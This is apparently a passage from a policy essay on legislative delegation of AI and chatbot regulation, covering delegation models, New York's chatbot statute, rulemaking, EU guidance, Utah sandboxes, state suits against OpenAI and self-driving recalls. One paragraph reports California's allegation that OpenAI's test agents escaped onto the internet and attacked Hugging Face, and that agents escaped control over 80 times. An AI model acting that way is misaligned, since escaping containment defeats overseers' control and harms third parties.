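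*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for people who delegate decisions to AI systems. It proves that someone willing to hand over every possible decision needs an agent with almost exactly the same values, while someone handing over one type of decision can accept an agent whose values differ considerably if it is accurate enough. The proof assumes that both parties calculate expected value perfectly, which neither legislators nor officials do. Still, it supports giving an agency power over age checks, for example, and being more careful about giving it power over chatbots in general.

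### Adding delay

The standard model leaves out time, which matters a good deal for products that change every few months. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that without a well-informed rule the legislature loses 4 a year, and that the agency's target is 1 point from its own. The agency can issue a regulation in six months. The legislature needs two years, but by then it is fully informed and hits its target exactly. Count the losses over five years:

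- If everyone waits for the legislature, it loses 4 a year for two years, a total of 8.
- If the agency rules and its regulation stays in force, the legislature loses 2 in the first six months and 1 a year for the remaining four and a half years, a total of 6.5.
- If the agency rules and the legislature replaces its regulation after two years, the total is 2 plus 1.5, or 3.5.

The last option is much better than the others because the agency covers the period when the legislature has nothing to offer. The results depend heavily on how much the two bodies' aims differ.

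| Gap in aims (a) | Wait for the legislature | Leave it to the agency | Agency first, then the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 8 |

Permanent delegation stops being worthwhile once the gap between the legislature's preferences and the agency's exceeds about 1.15. Temporary delegation remains worthwhile up to a gap of 2, so a legislature that plans to take the question back can use an agency whose preferences are further from its own.

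The choice also depends on the time horizon. With a gap of 1, permanent delegation produces a smaller loss than waiting over any period shorter than six and a half years. Over ten years, the loss is 11.5 from delegating and 8 from waiting. For a fifteen-year-old, who will be an adult in three years, the loss over that time is 4.5 if she relies on the agency and 8 if she waits. Her parents should therefore worry less about the agency's slightly different aims than a legislator planning for the next decade should.

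Two years is close to the 616 days between GPT-4o's flattering update and the start of New York's ban. Six months is optimistic for many agencies. If the agency also took two years, permanent delegation would lead to a loss of 11, and the legislature would do better to act itself.

The illustration assumes that the legislature is fully informed after two years, which is optimistic for a body with sixty staff. It ignores what companies would spend to comply with a regulation and then redesign their products for a statute. It also assumes that the agency's aims never change, though a new chief may arrive at any time. Finally, it assigns no value to having elected members make a moral choice in public.

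The legislature may also never return to the question, because an agency's regulation makes the problem less urgent and other bills compete for time. This does little harm when the gap is 1, because even permanent delegation is better than waiting. If the gap is 1.5, the legislature should delegate only if it is at least 61% likely to return.

Sometimes a legislature can't reverse an agency's decision even if most members want to. Suppose the lower house wants AI systems to have a warmth of 4, the upper house wants 5 and the governor wants 7, and they compromise on 5. The agency, which wants 8, issues a regulation that produces 7. Both houses would like to lower it, but the governor, who wants 7, vetoes the bill. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) describes this as the basic danger of delegating. An agency can move a policy to any point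 from which no change would please everyone whose consent is needed, in this case anywhere from 4 to 7.

### Delegation by a legislature that can't agree

The same obstacles to passing laws can make delegation more attractive. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) models a legislature in which a bill needs support from both wings, as in a Senate with a filibuster. The world changes between periods, so an unchanged law starts to have different effects.

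Suppose three pivotal senators want chatbots to have a warmth of 3, 5 and 7, and the current law produces 5. Next year's chatbots will shift the result to 3 or 7 with equal probability. The senator who wants 3 will block any correction if it moves to 3, and the senator who wants 7 will do the same if it moves to 7. If each senator's loss is the square of the distance between the result and the warmth they want, the middle senator will lose 4, and each of the others will lose either 0 or 16, an average of 8. An agency that wanted 5 and was free to adjust the policy would reduce these expected losses to 0 for the middle senator and 4 for the others. All three therefore gain by delegating before the change, even though they could not agree on a correction after it.

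Nobody in this model knows more than anyone else. The agency is useful because it can act when the senators would block one another. The senators have to delegate before they know whom the change will favour, because afterwards the senator it favours has no reason to agree. Congress would therefore find it easier to give an agency power over the next generation of chatbots while nobody can tell whether they will be warmer or colder. Callander and Krehbiel add that the result is rarely this neat, because whoever controls the bill uses it to gain some advantage for their own side.

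### What New York delegated

New York's legislature had no such deadlock over its chatbot bill, but it delegated anyway. Clause (h) of the Senate's final text lets the attorney general ban, by regulation, any other design feature that "simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship" or deceives minors. For example, a chatbot might show pulsing dots before each reply, as if somebody were typing. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the dots are an output suggesting that the chatbot is human, but the attorney general could settle the question by adding them to the list of banned features.

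The legislature dropped an earlier ban on outputs that encourage physical harm to others. The attorney general probably can't use clause (h) to restore it, because an output that urges a child to hit a classmate, for example, doesn't simulate companionship or deceive anyone about the machine.

She also can't shorten the list. A separate section lets her write regulations "necessary to effectuate and enforce" the statute, so she could probably define flattery to exclude accurate praise. She would find it much harder to let a chatbot remember last night's suicidal message, because the twelve-hour limit has no vague word for her to interpret. She could announce that she won't sue in such cases, but her successor could change that policy.

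This division of labour looks partly backwards. The legislature fixed the number of hours, where it had most to learn, and delegated the power to extend the prohibitions. The arrangement is reasonable for legislators who worry much more about missing a harmful feature than about banning a harmless one. The squared loss can't represent that preference because it treats errors in both directions alike. Legislators may also have trusted the attorney general to share their aims, since her office helped to develop the bill.

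The statute's provisions on age checks are better drafted. Until the attorney general issues regulations, a company may use any reasonable method that meets conditions in the statute. For instance, it must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies therefore have rules to follow from the first day, and the attorney general can improve them later.

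But under the statute she "may" write regulations, with no deadline. Her additions don't expire, and the legislature doesn't have to approve them. She also enforces them, and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A developer might lose a model that took months to train, so it has good reason to care who holds the office next.

### How legislatures keep control

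A legislature controls an agency most directly by writing a detailed statute. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan argued that legislators write more detailed laws when they distrust the executive and have the capacity to do so. Part of their evidence came from state statutes on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. Jo finds those results unclear because the book's method of combining statistical estimates may not support the conclusion. Other evidence is also mixed. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less when the president belonged to the other party, but a study of state welfare programmes found no such pattern.

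Writing detailed rules into law also has risks. In the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, Congress set import duties product by product and left agencies little to decide. Epstein and O'Halloran quote two legal scholars who say the industries largely supplied the numbers. A legislature that insists on precise figures for chatbots but can't produce them may end up taking them from the companies.

Skladany proposes another way to keep the value judgement in the legislature. Lawmakers would write several regimes now and state which facts would bring each into force. If research showed that AI harms children as social media has, restrictions on their access would tighten automatically, and if it showed benefits, schools would get more money for AI. In the model's terms, the legislature chooses a policy for every possible shock, and an agency only has to report which shock occurred. This would be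 ideal if legislators could list the possibilities and name a reliable measure for each. They can name one for unemployment, but people disagree about how to measure loneliness among teenagers, and an agency that chose the measure would be making much of the policy.

Legislators can also watch the agency after they delegate. They seldom have time to inspect its work, so they rely on the groups it affects to complain if it strays. Political scientists call this fire-alarm oversight. In New York, the Business Council and Common Sense Media would both notice a new regulation within hours, but the children it protects have no comparable organisation. The success of such oversight is hard to measure because, as Epstein and O'Halloran explain, a legislature that never punishes its agencies may have either lost control of them or controlled them so well that punishment is unnecessary.

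Sunset clauses, which Dickinson and Frazier favour, put the question back on the agenda when a law or regulation expires. In the illustration above, a sunset after two years leads to a total loss of 3.5 if the legislature passes its informed statute on time. If it passes nothing and the regulation lapses, the loss returns to 4 a year and the total is 15.5, compared with 6.5 if the agency's regulation had stayed in place. If the legislature would never revisit the regulation without a sunset, adding one lowers the expected loss only when the chance that the legislature passes nothing is below one in four.

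Rules that expire automatically can lapse simply because legislators fail to renew them. Congress's ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Idaho's regulations expire every year unless the legislature extends them. In 2019 legislators went home without doing so, and the governor reissued the ones he wanted as temporary regulations. The expiry requirement was meant to restrain the executive, but it let the governor decide what to keep from most of the state's regulatory code. For chatbots, a guaranteed legislative vote on replacing the agency's regulation would be safer than automatic expiry, because the regulation would stay in force if the vote failed.

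An approval vote comes earlier and keeps a regulation from taking effect until legislators accept it. Britain's Parliament must approve some regulations, but the House of Commons went more than four decades after 1979 without rejecting one. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber of Congress can't cancel an executive decision. Congress can require approval by both chambers and the president, but then a regulation has to clear the same obstacles as a bill, and the agency loses most of its advantage in speed. A vote might be worth requiring only for additions that change a statute's scope, such as extending New York's list to a new class of product.

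### What American courts allow

Courts also restrict what a legislature can hand over, and how. From 1984, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive.

Since the decision, if Congress wants an agency rather than the courts to define a vague term in a chatbot law, it must say so in the statute. If a federal statute simply banned "sycophancy", a court would have the last word on its meaning. If it banned "sycophancy, as the agency defines it by regulation", judges would have to respect that grant of power, but they would still check that the agency stayed within it and gave sensible reasons.

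Developers face some uncertainty whether an agency or the courts decide. An agency tends to apply a single outlook to everything it regulates, but that outlook can change with its leadership. Judges differ more from one another, but their precedents usually last longer. A company that needs years to recover the cost of a product may therefore prefer the courts, even if judges know less about AI.

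Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its constitutional power to legislate. But the Supreme Court has required only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it hasn't struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, 6–3, a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much telephone companies pay into a fund for phone and internet service. The majority found that Congress had stated a general policy and set boundaries. A law would probably meet this test if it directed an agency to stop chatbots from exploiting children's emotional attachment and described what exploitation involves.

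Such a law might still face the major questions doctrine. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance. A regulation on break reminders is unlikely to count as such a matter, but an agency that used an old consumer-protection statute to ban companion chatbots for everyone might well lose in court.

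Some critics want judges to limit delegation more strictly. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argues that delegation lets members of Congress avoid hard choices and escape blame for the results. Epstein and O'Halloran reply that legislators delegate selectively, mostly in areas they handle badly themselves, and that a stricter doctrine would strengthen congressional committees and interest groups. Their reply is convincing on technical matters. Schoenbrod's complaint is stronger when the open question is moral, because a member who votes to "protect children from harmful chatbots" and leaves the agency to define harm has told voters very little about what she thinks.

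State courts apply their own law when a state legislature delegates power, and New York's highest court has been stricter than the U.S. Supreme Court. It struck down a state health council's smoking ban in 1987 and New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks in 2014. In both cases it held that unelected officials had made a policy choice that belonged to legislators. The judges asked whether the officials had balanced social and economic goals on their own, whether they had made rules without guidance from legislators, whether legislators had tried and failed to agree on the same question, and whether the decision required expertise.

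The attorney general is in a better position than those health officials, because voters elect her and the statute expressly lets her add features. A ban on pulsing dots should survive a legal challenge. A ban on chatbots calling themselves "I", on the ground that the word simulates a relationship, would be easier to challenge. The legislature removed that ban from an earlier version of the bill, so a company would have a good argument that she was imposing a rule the legislature had already rejected.

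## How does an agency reach a ruling?

Once a legislature has delegated a question about AI to an agency, the agency must choose a procedure for answering it. It can write a regulation, publish guidance, decide individual applications, or act against a company it believes has done wrong. Such action includes lawsuits and emergency orders, which differ enough to be treated separately.

| Route | Speed | Binding force | Public input | Ease of reversal |
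|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Often one to four years, sometimes ten or more | Binds every company it covers | Anyone can comment before the rule is final | Hard, because repeal takes another rulemaking |
| Guidance | Months | Not binding, though careful companies follow it | Optional | Easy |
| Case-by-case decision | Months | Binds the applicant and signals what others can expect | Usually little | Fairly easy for future applicants |
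| Lawsuit | Months to file, often years to reach judgment | Binds the defendant after a judgment or settlement | None | Easy to drop, hard to undo after judgment |
| Emergency order | Days | Binds the recipient at once | None | Very easy |

### From proposal to court

Suppose a US federal agency wanted to forbid chatbots from saying they are sad when a child logs off. Its staff would draft the rule and estimate its costs and benefits. If the rule was significant, a White House office called OIRA would review it. The agency would then publish the proposal and invite comments, often for 30 to 60 days.

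A company might comment that its storytelling app says "I'm sad you have to go" only when it is playing a dragon. A psychologist might submit a study of how long children stay online after such messages. The agency doesn't have to agree with either, but it must answer the significant objections when it publishes the final rule. Companies can then sue, and judges may strike the rule down if the agency ignored the storytelling company's objection. A later administration that wants to repeal the rule must go through the same steps.

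An agency's process suits a question about values in one respect, because officials have to give reasons in public and face people who disagree, but it takes time.

### How long rules take

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traced 16 federal rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

Sixteen rules make a small sample, and agencies vary widely in how long they take. Cato Institute's *What regulatory ossification* gives a median of 13 months, though a few rules that agencies finished almost instantly lower this figure. The agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes took just over a year for its median rule. The Environmental Protection Agency's air office typically took two and a half years for a significant rule. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, completed just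 four rules in the period, taking an average of ten years from proposal to completion. Industry nearly always fights OSHA's rules, so the agency proceeds very carefully.

Since the early 1990s, many legal scholars have argued that rulemaking has "ossified". One of them, Thomas McGarity, blamed the growing number of steps that statutes, presidents and courts required. According to the Cato Institute's *Embracing ossification*, he thought agencies were setting policy by other means to avoid these steps.

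In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason and Susan Yackee tested the idea that procedural requirements seriously slow rulemaking, using data on all the active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They concluded that the results "largely disconfirm" it. Agencies issued many rules, fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect could weaken or reverse for proposals that had long been pending. Their second study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), covered 1950 to 1990 and again found only weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem.

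White House review doesn't seem to be the main cause of delay either. Legal Planet's *The slow pace of rulemaking* (2016) reports that the review takes an average of 5.8% of the total time for the most economically significant rules, or less than three months of a four-year process. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 environmental rules, in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found hardly any link between this review and how long a rule took to make.

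The legal scholar Richard Pierce disagreed in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He pointed out that calling rulemaking fast or slow requires a standard of comparison, and proposed using the deadlines that Congress writes into statutes, which agencies rarely meet. He also gave weight to the many specialists who work with particular agencies and consider ossification a serious problem.

Both sides may be right about different rules. Studies of issued rules tend to leave out those that officials never attempted because they expected a ten-year fight. The Yackees' findings are good evidence that an agency can decide in a year or so how often a chatbot must remind users to take a break. A rule on how much affection a companion chatbot may show would probably take longer, though perhaps not as long as OSHA's, because it would threaten the main attraction of some companies' products, and those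 companies can afford lawyers.

In June 2024, New York's governor signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children. The law left the details of age checks to the attorney general, whose office took almost fifteen months to publish a proposal. The same office now has the power to write age-check rules for chatbots.

An agency can sometimes issue a rule without first proposing it. In 84 of 123 major federal rules that GAO analysed in a later study, agencies cited a statute that allowed them to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for the normal process. Agencies often asked for comments afterwards but did not always reply to them. Congress could therefore get a chatbot rule sooner by setting a very short deadline, but the agency would then hear from parents and companies only after the rule was final.

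### Drafting rules with AI

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. In December, a presenter had told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* (2026). The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

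A current model can probably produce a competent first draft of many rules in that time, but drafting is only part of the process. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) proposed a regulation about how it makes regulations, and it published the final version 346 days later. A faster first draft would not have shortened that period, which began after the proposal was written.

AI could also shorten the later stages by sorting thousands of comments and drafting replies. But companies and campaigners can use the same models to write more comments, and somebody at the agency still has to decide which objections are right. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) notes that legal and policy experts usually do the work that officials hoped to hand over to AI. That work includes deciding what the rule should achieve. If an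 official asked Gemini for a rule about affectionate chatbots, the draft would have to balance a child's comfort against her independence. An official with 20 minutes for the task might not notice that the model had made this choice.

### Guidance and the EU's list of banned practices

The AI Act forbids systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines on this and the Act's other prohibitions, after a four-week consultation in late 2024.

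The examples are the most useful part of the Commission's guidelines. An AI toy breaks the ban if it keeps children interested by urging them to take on increasingly risky challenges. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking doesn't break it, because the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. The Commission also warns that a companion app that imitates human emotions could make users dependent on it and contribute to suicidal behaviour. That example resembles the fifteen-year-old's case, but a company still has to judge when dependence becomes significant harm. The guidelines don't settle whether merely preferring the chatbot to her classmates for a year would count.

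The Commission is more exact about a separate ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. It applies the ban to inferences from the body, including a person's voice and way of typing, but not to inferences from the content of a text. A school's chatbot may therefore infer that a pupil is unhappy from what she writes, but not from how hesitantly she types. Engineers can design a product to follow this distinction, though parents might find it odd.

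The European Commission can rewrite the guidelines without going back to the European Parliament, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. American agencies also issue guidance, as the Federal Trade Commission did with its statement on AI and accuracy. McGarity worried that agencies would turn to guidance simply because rulemaking had become so burdensome.

The Act also requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices once a year and report to legislators. EU legislators kept the power to add to that list but let the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses, which are legal but carry strict duties. The annual review gives legislators a regular occasion to reconsider the prohibitions, but a scandal can prompt them to do so sooner, as the Grok affair did.

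### Britain's fertility regulator

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has decided moral questions case by case since 1991. The act that limited embryo research to 14 days also made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without the authority's licence. Ministers appoint the authority's members, at least half of whom, including the chair, must come from outside medicine and embryo research.

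In 2001 the authority considered the case of Raj and Shahana Hashmi, whose young son Zain had a serious inherited blood disease and needed a transplant from a matching donor. Doctors could already take a cell from an early embryo and test it for the disease. The Hashmis wanted them to check the embryo's tissue type as well, so that blood from a new baby's umbilical cord could treat Zain. Parliament had not considered this in 1990, and doctors in the United States had first done it only a year before the Hashmis' case.

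The authority decided in December 2001 that it could permit the treatment under strict conditions, and it licensed the Hashmis' clinic the following February. One condition was that the embryo must be at risk of the disease, so that the test would also benefit the child who grew from it. In August 2002 the authority refused the Whitaker family under this condition. Their son Charlie had a rare anaemia that he did not seem to have inherited, so testing an embryo could help only him. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago and in 2003 had a baby who was a match for Charlie.

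A campaign group called Comment on Reproductive Ethics took the authority to court over the Hashmis' case. The High Court ruled in December 2002 that the authority had no power to license tissue matching. The Court of Appeal reversed this in April 2003, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the campaigners' final appeal two years later. The act allowed tests of whether an embryo was "suitable" to place in a woman. The campaigners took "suitable" to mean able to become a healthy child, but the appeal judges held that it could also mean suitable for this particular woman, who wanted to save her son. That reading would in principle let the authority license tests for eye colour. Lord Hoffmann answered that Parliament had created the authority to make ethical distinctions, and could step in if the authority made them badly.

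By then the authority had changed its own policy. In July 2004, after reviewing the evidence on risks to embryos and on the welfare of the children, it dropped the condition that had excluded the Whitakers. In 2008 the House of Commons voted 342 to 163 against banning tissue matching, and the resulting act allows it to help a brother or sister with a serious condition. The donated material may be cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue, but not a whole organ.

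Case-by-case decisions gave the Hashmis an answer within months, and Parliament could later vote with real families in mind. The same approach disadvantaged the Whitakers, who would have qualified on the same facts two years later. The authority was also subject to the courts, which took more than two years to confirm that it had the power to decide.

With mitochondrial donation, the order was reversed, and Parliament decided before the authority did. Some women carry faulty DNA in their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and can pass on fatal diseases. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg, so the child inherits a tiny amount of the donor's DNA. The 2008 act let ministers permit this only if both houses of Parliament agreed. The authority organised scientific reviews and a public consultation, and in February 2015 the Commons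 approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. The authority now approves each patient separately. By July 2025 doctors had reported the births of eight babies after the procedure.

An AI licensing body similar to the fertility regulator could approve designs, but not individual conversations, because there are far too many. For example, a developer might have to apply before it let a chatbot remember what teenagers confide in it, and the authority could allow this for a year with conditions on suicide risk. Parliament could make the fertility regulator effective because clinics were few, easy to find and already used to medical supervision. A chatbot company, however, can change its model at any time, so a licensing body would also need to decide which changes require a new application.

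### Utah's temporary exemptions

If a company's product might break an existing state rule, the company can ask Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in 2024, for an agreement that reduces or suspends the penalties for up to twelve months, with a possible extension. The office's first agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In 2025, after the office had studied such chatbots, the legislature passed a statute on them.

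In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs but excludes controlled ones such as opioid painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone, and it must refer doubtful cases to a human. The state has therefore provisionally allowed a machine to prescribe without a doctor's signature.

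Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but the figure came from the company, and renewals are a different task. A patient who feels well may need a blood test before taking the same pills for another six months. Utah's 250 checks do cover renewals, but they can't rule out rare errors. If the true error rate were 1.2%, doctors would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 250 renewals.

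A trial like this works best when people agree on what an error is. Doctors will mostly agree that a system shouldn't renew a drug that is damaging a patient's kidneys. Utah could run the same kind of trial with a warm chatbot and count how many teenagers saw less of their friends. But it would still have to decide how much comfort the chatbot would have to give other teenagers to justify that.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

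Enforcement against a carmaker can end in a recall. American attorneys general have sued AI companies mainly under consumer-protection statutes. Most of these statutes were written long before chatbots existed and forbid "unfair" or "deceptive" practices in general terms.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and feigned compassion to collect children's data. Florida also treats ChatGPT as a defective product. Under that theory, a court can ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, whether its dangers outweighed its benefits, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced those dangers.

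Those tests could produce a ruling about behaviour. Florida contends that no ordinary consumer expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, and few people would disagree. For a better design, it proposes that OpenAI leave out the harmful features and test more thoroughly, but it doesn't specify what a chatbot should say to a lonely teenager. Florida asked the court to forbid further violations of the state's consumer law and to impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful one. Even if Florida won all of this, OpenAI would have to work out for itself which replies were unfair.

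The case then spent part of the summer in federal court, until a judge returned it to Florida's own courts, as Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Two weeks later the state asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply until the case was decided. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, it would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party. The order would bar ChatGPT from talking to a fifteen-year-old in Florida at all, rather than regulate how it talks to her. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, quote OpenAI's reply that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

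The eight states that sued in October also relied on consumer law but stressed different behaviour. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports Iowa's allegation that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI answered that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average less than 15 minutes a day on it. That average is weak evidence about a girl who talks to the chatbot all evening, but it matters to a judge considering an order that covers every teenager.

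These are still allegations, and eight state courts could rule in eight different ways. The states may get more from a settlement. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state over teenagers' social media use for $18 billion and promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Such a deal can change a product sooner than a judgment would, but lawyers negotiate it in private, and parents can't comment on a draft.

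On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the behaviour of AI agents the company was testing. In July, the agents escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

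The court would have to decide how carefully a company must contain a model that it knows to be dangerous. The agents' conduct raises no new value question, because nobody argues that an AI should break into other people's computers. The suit also shows how hard it can be for an agency to get the facts. California complains that OpenAI answered its 30 September subpoena mostly with public information, the company's own blog posts and redacted messages.

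### The order to Anthropic

The US Commerce Department moved much faster. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone who was not an American national, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all users. The company said officials were worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safety controls. It considered the weaknesses minor and believed other companies' models shared them.

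The department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export-control statute as the likely basis. The statute lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but had never used one to cut off foreign nationals everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes doubts about whether the law allows the government to control the mere use of a model.

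The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

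If a model really could help someone build a weapon, a government would need to act within days, and no other route in the table is quick enough. But other developers learned very little from the order, because the department gave no figure for how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its controls. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and without a stated standard, some observers wondered whether it had singled the company out.

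In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. The administration later developed a framework for reviewing advanced models but did not release it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

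## What does the record on self-driving cars show?

Officials have been ruling on how self-driving cars behave for longer than they have on chatbots, and self-driving companies have had clearer instructions. Legislatures wrote rules about stop signs, school buses and speed long before software could drive, and anyone at the roadside can see whether a car obeys them. Harm is also fairly easy to count, because American companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

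NHTSA can also make a company change its cars. Under a 1966 statute, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency and fix it free of charge. If the company denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. Congress was thinking of brakes and steering, but its definition of a defect is broad enough to cover how software drives the car. The company can usually correct software wirelessly, so a software recall seldom requires a trip to a garage.

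### Tesla's rolling stop

On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent an update to a small group of customers testing its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta). A new feature, "rolling stop", let the car pass some stop signs without stopping. Tesla later reported the feature to NHTSA as a defect, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for its use. The feature had to be on in the car's settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every driver faces a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be good enough, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition wasn't met, the car stopped completely.

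Tesla had evidently thought about when a rolling stop is safe, and it knew of no crash or injury that the feature had caused. It met NHTSA to discuss the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 cars, and it planned to start sending out an update in early February to disable the feature. The recall was formally voluntary. Tesla's customer page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, describes it as proactive, which overstates Tesla's initiative. The feature had been in use for 15 months, and Tesla decided to disable it only ten days after the first meeting.

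The dispute was about whether a machine should follow the law or common practice. Many people roll through stop signs on empty roads, and there are some reasons to let a car do the same. A driver behind may not expect a full stop and may brake too late. Owners who find the software too strict may turn it off and drive less carefully themselves. Legislators also wrote the rule for people, who, unlike a car with cameras on all sides, can't look in every direction at once.

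The case for the law seems stronger. Two of Tesla's conditions depended on the software detecting other people. If it missed a child on a bicycle, the car wouldn't come to a full stop, so the safeguard would fail when she most needed it. A full stop gives the car and the child another second or two to react. A software flaw can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cars, unlike one driver's misjudgment at a junction. If Tesla thought the law was too strict, it could have asked legislators to change it, as Idaho's legislature did in 1982 when it let cyclists treat stop signs as give-way signs.

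NHTSA never had to make this argument in public. The recall form says only that entering the junction without stopping "may increase the risk of collision". It doesn't compare crash rates, and the public had no chance to comment. The result was also narrow, since disabling one feature did not make the cars stop reliably. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software, and Fortune (2023) listed failing to stop completely among the faults.

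### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must usually stop and wait until the bus driver turns the lights off. In September 2025 a car operated by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

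NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on to get out of its way after the software determined that they were blocking it. Both aims are reasonable, but the law had long put stopping for a school bus first. Waymo doesn't appear to have reversed that order deliberately. The change to the prediction software disrupted how the cars had previously balanced the two aims.

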